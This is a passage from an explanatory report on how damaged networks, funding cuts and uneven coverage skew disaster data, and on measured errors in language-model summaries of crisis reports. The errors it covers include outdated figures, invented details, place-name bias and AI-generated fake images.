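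*Timely wildfires characterization through EO data in response to emergencies* (Losco, Di Ciollo and colleagues, 2026) lists other limits that an image model can't remove, including when satellites pass overhead and whether they can reach a ground station. Sending the data can also take far longer than analyzing it, as it did with the Florida drone images in 2024.

AI helps when there are more buildings than people can label in time. The Venezuelan collection covers about 220,000 buildings. Students who labelled drone images for CLARKE's developers took a median of two seconds per building. At that pace, one person would need about 122 hours to label the collection, and 20 people would need about six. A model can do that work much sooner, but checking then becomes the slow step. Four days after the first AI labels came out, volunteers had finished checking only one area. Releasing unchecked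 labels would remove that delay, and it might be reasonable for choosing where to send survey teams, but it would be reckless for choosing which houses to demolish.

Automation could also shorten the time before anyone requests a map. Friedemann and colleagues found that civil protection staff still have to work out the affected area by hand from warnings, forecasts and observations, then find out which satellites will pass over it. Their tool combines those sources, proposes an area and matches it with upcoming satellite passes. The abstract doesn't give a measured time saving, but the tool addresses a delay that faster image analysis would not reduce.

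## What happens when the worst-hit places send the fewest reports?

Staff who use incoming reports to work out the extent of a disaster area depend on people there being able to send them. Two days after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, the country had lost 55% of its internet connectivity, but St Elizabeth, one of the worst-hit parishes, had lost 90%. By 3 November the national loss had fallen to 20%, while St Elizabeth's was still 70%. These figures come from *ETC Situation Report #02* (2025), published by the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, the UN-led group that restores communications after disasters.

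Blocked roads cut off the same parish. IBTimes UK's *The Agonising Wait* reported that, according to the parish's fire superintendent, authorities had not reached about 15 of roughly three dozen communities. It also reported that rescue officials admitted they did not know how many people had died in the isolated areas. A Jamaica Red Cross spokeswoman told ABC News (2025) that responders had lost communication with some hard-hit communities.

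When damage stops people from sending reports, the number of reports can fall as need rises. This causes representational bias, a systematic difference between the people or places in a dataset and those the disaster affected. Collecting more reports through the same channel doesn't reduce the bias, because the same people are still missing. Losing reports at random would do less harm. If every parish lost half its reports, officials would have less information, but the parish with the most damage would probably still send the most reports.

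Earthquakes can reduce reports from the worst-hit places within minutes. According to *Rapid determination of seismic influence field based on mobile communication big data*, a study of an earthquake in Sichuan, phone base stations usually go out of service when the intensity at the epicentre reaches VIII on a twelve-point scale. Phone location data then drop most sharply near the hardest-hit area.

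People who still have a signal may not send reports because they have more urgent things to do. After the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey in 2023, 1,232 people reported within 10 minutes what they had felt, but few reports initially came from where the shaking was strongest. Henning Lilienkamp, who studied the reports, explained in *Crowdsourced reports can quickly identify an earthquake's impact* (2023) that people there look for shelter and rescue others before they fill in a form on their phones.

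Lilienkamp's team also used felt reports to estimate the chance that an earthquake had done serious harm. Their model could not reliably identify high-impact earthquakes, but every earthquake to which it gave less than a 1% chance of serious harm was low-impact, according to Eos' *Felt Reports Could Shake Up Earthquake Response*. An agency might therefore use felt reports to decide that an earthquake needs no response. But this result applies to whole earthquakes, so it does not justify ignoring a village that sends few or no reports after a destructive one.

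### Two districts and a misleading ranking

Suppose district A has 1,000 people in need and district B has 2,000. The phone network still covers 80% of those in A but only 10% of those in B, and one in ten people with coverage sends a report. A then sends 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 80 reports, and B sends 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20. A tool that ranks districts by number of reports puts A first, and one that divides aid in proportion to reports gives A 80% of it, although two thirds of the people in need are in B.

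An analyst can correct for this by dividing the reports by the connected share and the reporting rate:

people in need = reports ÷ (connected share × reporting rate)

For A, this gives 80 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = 1,000, and for B, 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 2,000. But the analyst needs to know the connected share, and the estimate for B is very sensitive to it.

| Connected share the analyst assumes for B | Estimated people in need in B |
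|---|---|
| 80%, as in A | 250 |
| 40% | 500 |
| 20% | 1,000 |
| 10%, the true share | 2,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 |

Assuming any share above 20% for B puts A first again, and an analyst with only pre-disaster figures would probably assume far more. Even with the right share, the estimate for B is less reliable, because each report from B stands for 100 people and each report from A for 12.5. Five extra reports by chance would add 500 people to B's total and about 60 to A's. If B's network fails completely, the formula divides zero by zero, and any number of people in need would produce no reports.

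A national average can be nearly as misleading as an old figure. On 30 October, connectivity was at about 45% of its normal level across Jamaica but about 10% in St Elizabeth. If those figures are the shares of people still connected, an analyst who used the national one to scale up St Elizabeth's reports would estimate less than a quarter of the true need. Connectivity in the parish rose to 30% by 3 November, so reports could have tripled without anyone's situation getting worse.

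Responders can use data to help estimate the connected share. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, began mapping connectivity in near real time on the day Melissa struck and made the data available to responders. Such a map measures networks, but it doesn't show how many people in need have a charged phone, or how many of those will use it to send a report.

### Who appears in phone and social media data

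Coverage is uneven even before a disaster. In *One country, multiple portraits*, Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026) compared phone location data from two sources, Facebook and Veraset (a company that combines data from many apps), with Mexico's 2020 census in all 2,478 municipalities. Coverage here means the number of users in the data divided by the number of residents in the census.

| Measure | Facebook | Multi-app data |
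|---|---|---|
| Inequality of coverage (Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal coverage everywhere) | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Coverage in a municipality with ten times the population | About 1.1 times as high | About 2.2 times as high |
| Similarity of errors in neighbouring municipalities (Moran's I, where values near 0 mean no pattern) | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The middle row is calculated from the fitted curves, in which coverage rises with population to the power of 0.03 for Facebook and 0.35 for the multi-app data. A tenfold increase in population therefore multiplies coverage in the multi-app data by about 2.2. An agency that distributed supplies in proportion to the number of devices in that data would tend to give each resident of a large municipality more than twice as much as each resident of one with a tenth of the population.

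Neighbouring municipalities tend to have similar errors, so combining their data doesn't cancel the errors out. Digital access and wealth best explained the gaps in the multi-app data, while the make-up of the population best explained those in Facebook's, so a correction for one would not suit the other. Cabrera and colleagues could measure this because Mexico has a good census. Many countries that receive humanitarian aid have no recent census, and the comparison doesn't include the further data lost when a disaster knocks out the network.

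Those losses matter a great deal when analysts use phones to count displaced people. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) sets out a method that compares where a phone is each day with where its user would normally be. People whose phones disappear from the network can't be classified as displaced or not. Phone owners are also more likely to be young, urban and better off, and data from a single operator are further skewed by that company's market share.

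Suppose a mobile operator sees 1,000 phones in a town before an earthquake and 600 afterwards, 150 of them outside the town. Of the phones still visible, 25% have left. But if none of the 400 missing phones left, the share of all 1,000 that left is 15%, and if all of them did, it is 55%. More precise locations for the 600 visible phones would not narrow that range.

Phone data can still help responders find people whom other methods miss. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* describes a sudden emergency in 2025 in which the World Food Programme (WFP) used mobile operators' data to locate 70,000 newly displaced people and bring them rations. This use of the data did not require a complete count of people in need.

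Social media data have another gap, because a post helps a rescue team only if somebody can tell where it came from. In *DisImpact* (2026), which measures the effects of hurricanes and wildfires from social media, the researchers could tie between 19% and 65% of posts to a place in each of six sets, and they left the rest out of the spatial analysis. *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026) still describes representativeness as a central challenge for this kind of research, since social media users choose to take part and are not a random sample of the population.

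The most encouraging evidence comes from an earthquake study summarised in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026). A county map based on damage reports from Twitter resembled the official map of felt shaking and stabilised within about 12 to 14 hours. However, the official map came from *Did You Feel It?*, which also relies on reports that the public volunteers online. The two maps could therefore agree even if both missed a place without power or internet. County averages can also hide a town that sent no reports.

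### Estimating floods that nobody reported

Researchers have tried to estimate the reporting rate from the reports themselves. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses street-flood reports to New York's 311 line from Hurricane Ida in 2021. About four hours into the storm, 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts had reported a flood. The other 2,044 included both dry tracts and flooded ones where nobody had called.

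Their model uses the fact that floods spread across boundaries. If a tract is silent but its neighbours report water, it is probably flooded too. How probable depends on how often its residents report floods. If *p* is the chance of a flood judging by the neighbours, and *r* is the chance that somebody reports a flood when there is one, the chance that a silent tract is flooded is:

p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

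If a tract where *p* is 0.6 sends no reports, its chance of a flood falls to 13% when residents report 90% of floods, but only to 57% when they report 10%. The model estimated that reporting rates in New York ranged from near 10% to 90%. On average, white residents' rates were 24% higher than Black residents' and 18% higher than Hispanic residents'. An earlier study, *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness* (2022), similarly found that single-parent households and minority groups were under-represented in 311 reports from Ida and Tropical Storm Imelda.

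The researchers had no record of where flooding occurred, so they tested whether the model could predict which tracts would report over the following days. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for two simpler methods. A version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere did just as well. This is unsurprising because the test treats a flooded tract as dry if it never reports, and the version that lets rates vary is meant to find those tracts.

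The two versions would lead to inspections in different places, though. When Agostini and colleagues used each to choose 100 tracts with no reports to inspect, the version with varying rates selected tracts whose residents were closer to the overall population in race and education. This is fairer if the flood hit all groups about equally. If it hit poorer areas harder, as the deaths from Ida suggest, matching the population would still give those areas too few inspections.

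Duplicate reports offer another way to estimate reporting rates. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the time until other people report it indicates how readily residents report such problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) applies this method to New York and Chicago. The method works mainly for public problems that several people come across independently, so it would not help much with a family trapped in a basement. Rates from an ordinary month also may not hold during a blackout. The neighbour method has trouble with large blackouts too, because reports from the surrounding tracts stop at the same time.

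### When silence is a signal

A sudden drop in data from an area can be evidence of damage. If base stations in a district normally register 5,000 phones on a weekday afternoon but register only 400 ten minutes after an earthquake, a coordinator has good reason to send a reconnaissance flight, even if nobody there has reported anything.

Chinese researchers used changes in mobile network and Wi-Fi activity to estimate the area affected by an earthquake at Dingri in Tibet. *Dynamic Population Distribution and Perceived Impact Area* compares four counts from before and after the earthquake: active base stations, active Wi-Fi hotspots, mobile devices, and devices connected to Wi-Fi. The researchers describe their validation as preliminary.

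Silence from an area helps responders decide where to look much more than it helps them decide how many tents to send. Phones also go quiet when a distant power line fails or everyone has evacuated, and in Jamaica thieves took fuel and equipment from telecommunications sites. The method also requires a normal level of activity for comparison, and a mountain village with three phones has too little for a drop to be noticeable. Places that were already the hardest to count therefore remain so after the disaster.

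### How gaps sustained themselves in Yemen

People can also go uncounted because somebody blocks the count or it lacks funding. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, studied this in Yemen, where conflict had left about 20 million of the country's 30 million people in need of aid. In early 2021 they interviewed 25 managers and analysts, 20 from response organisations and five from donors. They also examined 47 reports and datasets and found four kinds of systematic error.

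| Kind of bias | How it arose | Example from Yemen |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Authorities, donors and agency leaders put pressure on the figures | One interviewee described reworking numbers 17 times because they did not satisfy donors or agency leaders |
| Accessibility | Permits, fighting and disease kept survey teams out | A nutrition survey left out three districts because of the war |
| Topical | Taboos and funders' priorities kept subjects out of surveys | Organisations had to remove questions about sexual violence and the recruitment of children |
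| Sampling | Survey methods reached some groups more easily than others | In one assessment of 53 people, 87% were men |

These biases affected the main document for deciding where food aid should go. Aid agencies rank areas on the five-phase scale they also use to identify famine, but the map for Yemen was blank across its most densely populated areas. Most of these areas were in the north and were either contested or controlled by the Houthi movement. One interviewee said the year's assessments covered only the southern governorates, home to about 30% of the population.

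Paulus and colleagues argue that such gaps sustain themselves. Donors want evidence of a problem before they fund work on it, but an organisation needs money for shelters and psychological support before it can collect evidence on sexual violence. If it lacks that money, few cases are recorded, and donors see little reason to fund the work. Organisations with large budgets run large surveys on the subjects in their mandates, and the results support further funding for those subjects. One interviewee doubted that food insecurity was Yemen's biggest problem and thought it dominated partly because a large organisation could afford to survey it.

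The interviews and documents support the individual steps of this cycle, but the researchers did not follow funding over time, so they can't say how much money the cycle misdirected. They interviewed only English speakers and read only English documents, which probably left out some local views. They avoided the word "bias" in their questions, so interviewees were less likely to describe it just because a question had suggested it. Some of the causes are specific to war. After an earthquake or flood, broken roads are more likely than refused permits to explain why a district has no data.

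### Funding cuts since 2025

Large funding cuts in 2025 have widened the gaps in humanitarian data. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) assesses whether a standard set of data, covering categories such as displaced people, food prices and roads, exists for 22 humanitarian operations. The report comes from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The figures for the start of 2025 come from the previous edition, *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2025* (2025).

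| State of the data | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Available and up to date | 74% | 68% |
| Available but outdated | 17% | 21% |
| Unavailable | 9% | 11% |

The decline was small compared with the cuts, partly because agencies postponed lay-offs and concentrated on the most severe crises. Many of those lay-offs have since gone ahead. In early 2026, the UN's refugee and migration agencies reported about 40% fewer data staff, and OCHA had cut its information management capacity in field offices by about 25%. The migration agency had covered all of Somalia in 2024 but now expected to collect data in four or five locations there.

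The availability of up-to-date population baselines fell by 45%, more than in any other category. Analysts need those baselines to calculate what share of a population their reports cover, so the cuts have also made representational bias harder to detect. The overall percentages may overstate how complete the remaining data are, because a dataset can have "broad geographic coverage", and so count as available, while omitting the worst-hit districts.

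WFP conducted 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. Its staff visited markets a third less often, and it no longer monitors some areas that it considers less vulnerable. In Sudan, where there was famine, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place. These figures come from the Center for Global Development article, whose co-author directs food security analysis at WFP and is asking donors to fund more of this analysis. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, according to the article.

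Missing data have already made global hunger appear to fall. The 2026 *Global Report on Food Crises* counted 266 million people facing high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025, down from 296 million the year before, according to the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service. But the new total covers 47 countries and territories instead of 53. Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which together accounted for more than 27 million people in 2024, lacked comparable data for the new report, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). Those 27 million people make up nearly all of the apparent drop. Among the people the report covered, the share facing acute food insecurity rose slightly, from 22.3% to 22.9%.

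### How a model repeats the gap

If developers train a model on records from districts like A and B, using the number of reports as the measure of need, the model will associate need with whatever the well-connected districts have in common, such as paved roads and dense housing. Testing it on other reports collected the same way could hide this error, just as testing a damage model on image labels hides damage that the labellers couldn't see. Maria Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, warns that models may associate urgency with "historical visibility" for this reason, and that unrepresentative test data can create false confidence in them.

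The model's output can then shape the data for its next version. Suppose an agency divides ten assessment teams in proportion to the reports, sending eight to A and two to B. If each team records ten more cases, that adds 80 in A and 20 in B. Combined with the original reports, the totals are 160 and 40, the same four-to-one ratio as before. The new data seem to confirm the ranking, but they only reflect where the agency sent its teams. Retraining the model on them would not reveal that B has twice as many people in need.

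Haas presents this as a risk but does not measure it in a deployed system. She also notes that human judgement has blind spots, which AI can sometimes expose, so an AI system should be compared with whatever the agency would use instead. The numbers in the example would be the same if a clerk assigned the teams using a spreadsheet.

### Blank areas on the map

On a map, an area nobody has checked often looks the same as one where somebody checked and found no damage. A map of St Elizabeth based on what responders had seen would have been blank for about 15 communities, and a coordinator in Kingston looking for clusters of markers would have found them in the places responders had already reached.

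This mistake also affects judgements about whole crises. In 2018 and 2019, aid officials warned of an approaching famine in Yemen, and Médecins Sans Frontières replied that nobody had data good enough to declare one imminent. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* uses the dispute to argue that a lack of evidence for famine is not evidence that there is none. It also describes two surveys in Darfur, Sudan, in 2004. A survey supported by the World Health Organization covered displaced people and found death rates above the emergency threshold in the north and west. A WFP survey also included settled residents and found rates below the threshold, but in North Darfur it could measure deaths only in secure areas. The surveys covered different people and months, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Even so, an official who saw only WFP's average could easily have assumed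 it included the places that were too dangerous to survey.

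## What do language models do with conflicting, outdated or fabricated reports?

Some reports reach responders but have no effect because nobody has time to read them. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that collected more than 94 million tweets in the month after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. About two million mentioned a specific place. At five seconds per tweet, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would need almost 12 days to read those two million, and by then most calls for help would be too old to act on.

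The project used a language model, Mistral-NeMo, to find posts about missing people, shelter and other needs. On a test sample of 500 tweets, it found 72% of the relevant posts, while a keyword search found 13%. For every 72 relevant posts the model found, it also returned about 61 irrelevant ones. Mistral-NeMo dates from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the test shows that a keyword search can miss most relevant posts.

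Formal reports also accumulate. Staff commonly compile the first situation report by hand within 24 hours and update it daily, according to LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, the announcement of a contest to automate part of this work. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) cites findings that the intended readers rarely open many of these reports, particularly in the UN system. A language model's summary may therefore cover reports that nobody would have read. But if the summary is wrong, it can do more harm than an unread report, because somebody may act on it.

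### From documents to a summary

A language model's training data contain nothing about a flood that happened yesterday. Reporting tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents, give the model the most relevant passages and ask it to write from them.

Decostanzi and colleagues built such a system with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, and tested it on 1,117 documents about 13 crises. The software takes one week's documents about a country, splits them into four-sentence paragraphs and groups these by topic. GPT-4o writes questions about each group, and Gemini discards any that seem vague, political or off the subject. A search program then looks for paragraphs that match each remaining question, using several wordings of the question, and favors paragraphs that rank high in several searches. Gemini writes an answer with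 citations, and GPT-4o condenses the answers into summaries. A full report costs less than $2.

Information can be lost before either model starts writing the report. Gemini's filter removed about 24% of the questions that human annotators would have kept, and the system does not look for answers to discarded questions. SmartBook, an earlier system that the researchers used for comparison, drops any topic group containing only two documents, which excluded a substantial part of this collection. This rule could exclude a village that appears in only two reports but would keep a rumour that 50 outlets repeat.

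### Three reports and one number

Suppose an earthquake strikes a province with two districts on 1 June, and three reports on displacement follow.

| Date of report | Area | People displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Whole province | 20,000 |
| 4 June | Northern district | 14,000 |
| 5 June | Southern district | 18,000, including an unconfirmed 5,000 staying with relatives |

A careful analyst would write that about 32,000 people were displaced by 4 to 5 June, that 5,000 of them were unconfirmed, and that anyone who moved south between the two counts may have been counted twice. A summary that gives a single number for the province can be wrong in several ways, each leading to a different order for tents.

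| What goes wrong | Summary | Tents ordered, at one per five people |
|---|---|---|
| The southern report never enters the database | 14,000 displaced | 2,800 |
| The search returns only the oldest report | 20,000 displaced | 4,000 |
| The model adds all three figures | 52,000 displaced | 10,400 |
| The model drops the caveat | 32,000 displaced | 6,400, of which 1,000 may be unnecessary |
| The model invents a detail | 32,000 displaced in 40 camps | 6,400, sent to camps that may not exist |

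Citations help with only some of these errors, because a reader who checks the source for 14,000 or 20,000 will find a genuine report containing that number. The ranking method that Decostanzi and colleagues describe does not consider a paragraph's date, although limiting the collection to one week keeps out very old figures. Their software also matches each claim to a document to correct wrong citations, with shared keywords counting for 80% of the score. Two reports on the same province may share almost every word except the figure, so this step could attach a valid citation to an outdated count.

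Annotators checked 983 claims from the system against the cited passages. The passages fully or partly supported between 82% and 87% of the claims (the paper's table and text give different figures). About 5.1% of citations were incorrect, and 3.0% involved content the model had made up. Another 4.5% supported a claim only by inference, for example when the model had combined several sources. The careful analyst's 32,000 is also such an inference, so a reader can't treat all of these as mistakes.

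Five humanitarian specialists, four from UNICEF, compared the system with SmartBook and a plain summariser. They liked the system's structure, but none of the three scored particularly well for reliability.

### Outdated answers from newer models

Newer models still occasionally give outdated answers. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company or what a drug label says. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, and six configurations of models with downloadable weights. Every model received the same search results, which always included a page with the current answer.

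When the models answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. With its own web search, Luna answered without opening a page more than half the time.

That comparison doesn't prove that reading the page prevents the error, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than others. A smaller test is more convincing. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never when the researchers put the same page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, still accepted the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases with the page in its prompt.

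The rates could be higher or lower for disaster figures. A footballer has one current club, whereas a displacement count may change daily and leave old versions online. But a model has no memory of a new disaster that could conflict with what it retrieves. In the duty officer's example, if the search extract contains the 20,000 from 2 June, a model that opens no pages has no basis for reporting any other figure.

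### Reports that look complete

A draft can cover every expected subject and still lack most of the official figures. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash to write situation reports from tweets about five disasters between 2017 and 2019, and compared 261 of these drafts with 121 professional reports. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each one for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, funding and access. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of drafts scored 0.827 and the professional reports scored 0.821. That difference could easily be due to chance, and three other models used as judges scored the professional reports higher.

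The drafts' numbers were much less complete. For the three disasters with the most data, the drafts contained only 5.4% to 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day. They contained 12.5% to 52.1% of the figures for deaths, injuries and missing people.

The models invented few numbers. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the drafts also appeared in that day's tweets, and when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 24 were genuine. Most of the official figures never appeared in the tweets. An automatic search matched 14% to 20% of them, but only four of the 25 matches that Kumar checked referred to the same thing. Five of 50 figures that the search marked as absent were in fact in the tweets. Adjusting for both errors suggests that the tweets contained about 11% of the official figures, although the samples are too small for a precise estimate.

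A stronger model could not have recovered the rest from the same tweets; it would have needed hospital counts, government bulletins or agency surveys. Kumar used a labelled sample of English-language tweets, with at most 400 per draft, so a wider collection might have contained more. In all five disasters, the drafts also omitted details such as their date and issuing organisation more often than professional reports did. Without a date, readers of the displacement summary could not tell that 20,000 was the older figure.

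### Too many findings, and findings that conflict

Language models can extract too much when their instructions are loose. Zhang and Oussalah (2026), in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, tested whether models could extract the reported effects of cash aid from 100 humanitarian reports. Experts found an average of 2.2 effects per report. Three older models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, extracted between 7.4 and 13.8, many of them about other kinds of aid. When told to look only for cash aid, the models extracted between 1.6 and 2.8.

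Qwen-Plus did best when it also had to copy out a supporting passage for each effect, scoring 90.7% on a combined F1 measure covering the aid, the outcome, the direction of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored only 78% on the strength of the evidence, where a confident summary of weak evidence would lose marks.

Zhang and Oussalah then combined the conflicting findings. They grouped them by type of disaster and type of source, calculated the shares that were positive, negative or unchanged in each group, and weighted every group equally so that a source with many findings would not dominate the result. On average, 91% of the evidence linked cash aid to better food outcomes. However, the method measures agreement between reports, and organisations may be keener to write about programmes that worked.

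Averaging makes sense for a general question like whether cash aid helps, but not for the three displacement reports, where 14,000 and 18,000 are both correct because they describe different districts. A model has to establish whether reports disagree before it can resolve a conflict between them.

### Place names that change the answer

Models can also add details from their training that appear nowhere in the evidence. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed overhead images to 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked whether they showed buildings damaged by a disaster. Sometimes the researchers added a sentence that named a place but mentioned no disaster.

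| Place named before the question | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The true location, where a disaster had occurred | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| Somewhere without a well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

False reports rose to 21.6% when the models were given the disaster's date as well as its location. The models were partly answering from what they had learned about the event. They reported damage in a plain grey image 9.2% of the time when given the place and date, compared with 0.8% without them. When models with downloadable weights did not recognise a recent disaster, naming its place and date did not increase their false reports.

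The names affected simulated rescue decisions as well. The models had one team to send to either a damaged site or an intact one. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it, rather than the damaged site, had the disaster-linked name. In a real response, this could draw teams towards places with famous past disasters and away from places that rarely make the news, which may already be sending fewer reports.

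Instructing the models to rely only on the image cut the effect of place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but the share of real damage they detected fell by 21.3 points. Telling the models the true share of damaged buildings still left an effect of 6.6 points. Most of the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and no human analyst reviewed their answers, so a system in actual use might do better. Chen and colleagues tested images, so it is unclear whether place names distort summaries of written reports in the same way.

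### GANNET SituationHub

Data Friendly Space's GANNET SituationHub uses retrieval and summarisation to analyse humanitarian crises. Paris Peace Forum's *GANNET* (2025) lists a deployment for Sudan and another in development for the Middle East. People select the sources, and analysts review the output before publication and can overrule it.

*Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, gives the most detailed account of the system's errors. Mahanta is a humanitarian analyst and Johnson led research at Data Friendly Space, so this is largely the developer's own account. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system automatically took in media content that the Myanmar Information Management Unit later identified as government propaganda, even though the system's sources had been selected in advance. The material entered the analysis before anyone noticed, and staff then removed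 it from the outputs meant to inform the response.

In another case, GANNET cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon, the wrong country, because the system had stored and tagged its sources incorrectly. The system also combined Gaza and the West Bank into one analysis, which hid the severity of conditions in Gaza. Data Friendly Space reconfigured it to analyze conditions by governorate, an administrative district within each territory.

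The developer, Data Friendly Space, makes stronger claims in its marketing. Its page *GANNET Virtual Assistant*, about a related chatbot, promises "reliable, bias-free information". On another of its pages, *Human Intelligence Powered by AI*, the Myanmar director of the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe calls GANNET "a very useful tool in building our earthquake response". That page also includes an endorsement from one of the developer's own senior analysts.

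These statements are evidence that aid workers use GANNET and that some like it, but they don't show how often it is wrong. Mahanta and Johnson can describe only the errors that somebody caught, and no independent evaluation appears to have measured how many the analysts miss. The study by Decostanzi and colleagues didn't measure GANNET's errors because it tested a different system, although Data Friendly Space supplied the documents and one of the five specialists.

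### The picture of Carlisle Bridge

Fabricated reports can affect operations even when no language model is involved. On 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England, and a picture spread online that appeared to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it and found no damage. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News (2025).

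The UK rail minister, Lord Hendy, confirmed the case in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), calling the picture AI-generated. Five days earlier, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) had described AI as only the suspected source and said that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, wrote that Network Rail had fallen for a hoax, but according to Hendy, staff treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. In such cases they slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while checking cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure. This is reasonable even if the picture is probably fake. If a train crossing a badly damaged bridge would do 10,000 times as much harm as the delay, stopping trains is worthwhile whenever the chance of such damage is above one in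 10,000.

The same caution causes long delays when there are many fakes. After a large earthquake, four inspection crews spending an hour and a half at each site would need 15 hours to check 40 pictures, and a bridge that really was damaged might be the last one they inspect.

Software can't be relied on to filter out fake pictures first. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* (2025) describes an AI-generated picture of an injured man that circulated after an attack on a British train. The chatbot Grok's answer to users was that it "appears to be a genuine photo", and Google Lens's AI overview wrongly identified it as a still from a BBC news report. This was one picture and neither tool is a specialised detector, so the case provides no error rate. Measured rates at which responders or software detect fake disaster pictures are much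 harder to find than examples of individual failures.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the Lancaster case in a public database of AI incidents, omits some of the uncertainty. It describes the picture as AI-generated without qualification and says that Network Rail mistook it for real. The press reports behind the entry may also have lacked the caveats. If a similar tool had summarised the original posts for a duty officer, the officer might have read that the bridge was badly damaged without seeing the picture.

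## Why do response teams act on data they know to be flawed?

A duty officer who doubts a report often needs another agency's information to check it. The police may have closed a road that a summary lists as open, or a fire crew may have searched a building that the map marks as collapsed. If the agency that collected this information doesn't share it, the officer may know the report is incomplete but have nothing better to act on. But teams also keep using flawed data when the missing information is available in the same room.

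### Six exercises in the port of Rotterdam

*Challenges and obstacles in sharing and coordinating information during multi-agency disaster response* (Bharosa, Lee and Janssen, 2009) includes observations of six exercises held in Rotterdam in June 2007, each with about 30 participants. Four simulated a gas leak near a residential area, and two simulated explosions on a cruise ship carrying the Dutch royal family. The police, fire brigade, ambulance service and harbour police had control rooms in the same building, but they shared little information because they had no formal arrangement for doing so.

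The agencies did have shared systems, including a digital map and a mailing system for situation reports. Of the 75 participants who answered a survey, 86% said these systems fitted poorly with their own agency's, and 89% said sharing information through them took extra effort. The operators all came from one agency and had no training in what the others needed, so many answered requests but sent out little on their own initiative.

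People also got little reward for sharing. About three quarters of respondents said that a law or a higher authority required them to share, but 68% disagreed that their station received public credit when its information helped another agency. While 88% said that other agencies' information was important to their objectives, 24% thought that sharing their own was unnecessary for those objectives. Bharosa and colleagues conclude that relief workers care mainly about receiving information. The survey supports a weaker version of this conclusion, since most respondents did not say that sharing was unnecessary.

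Overload made the problem worse. Commanders at the scene spent half an hour or more collecting information and directing their own agency, then 15 minutes with the other commanders, before starting again. Many staff feared that irrelevant information would distract them, and they seemed just as reluctant to burden others with it. So they had to guess what information another agency needed without knowing its work. A fire officer who notices that the wind has turned, for example, may not know that the ambulance service is treating casualties downwind.

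One commander ignored the digital map and planned the route to the incident on paper because, he said, earlier experience had taught him not to trust the software. The researchers don't report whether the map was wrong, so it is unclear whether ignoring it led to a better or worse route.

Fewer than half of the 180 participants answered the survey. The software is now almost 20 years old, but the organisational problems are less likely to have changed. *Facilitators and barriers to effective information sharing during international disaster response*, by Waring, Humann and Dawson, cites 30 years of UK public inquiries which show that differences in terminology and goals repeatedly hindered agencies from sharing information.

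### Information bubbles

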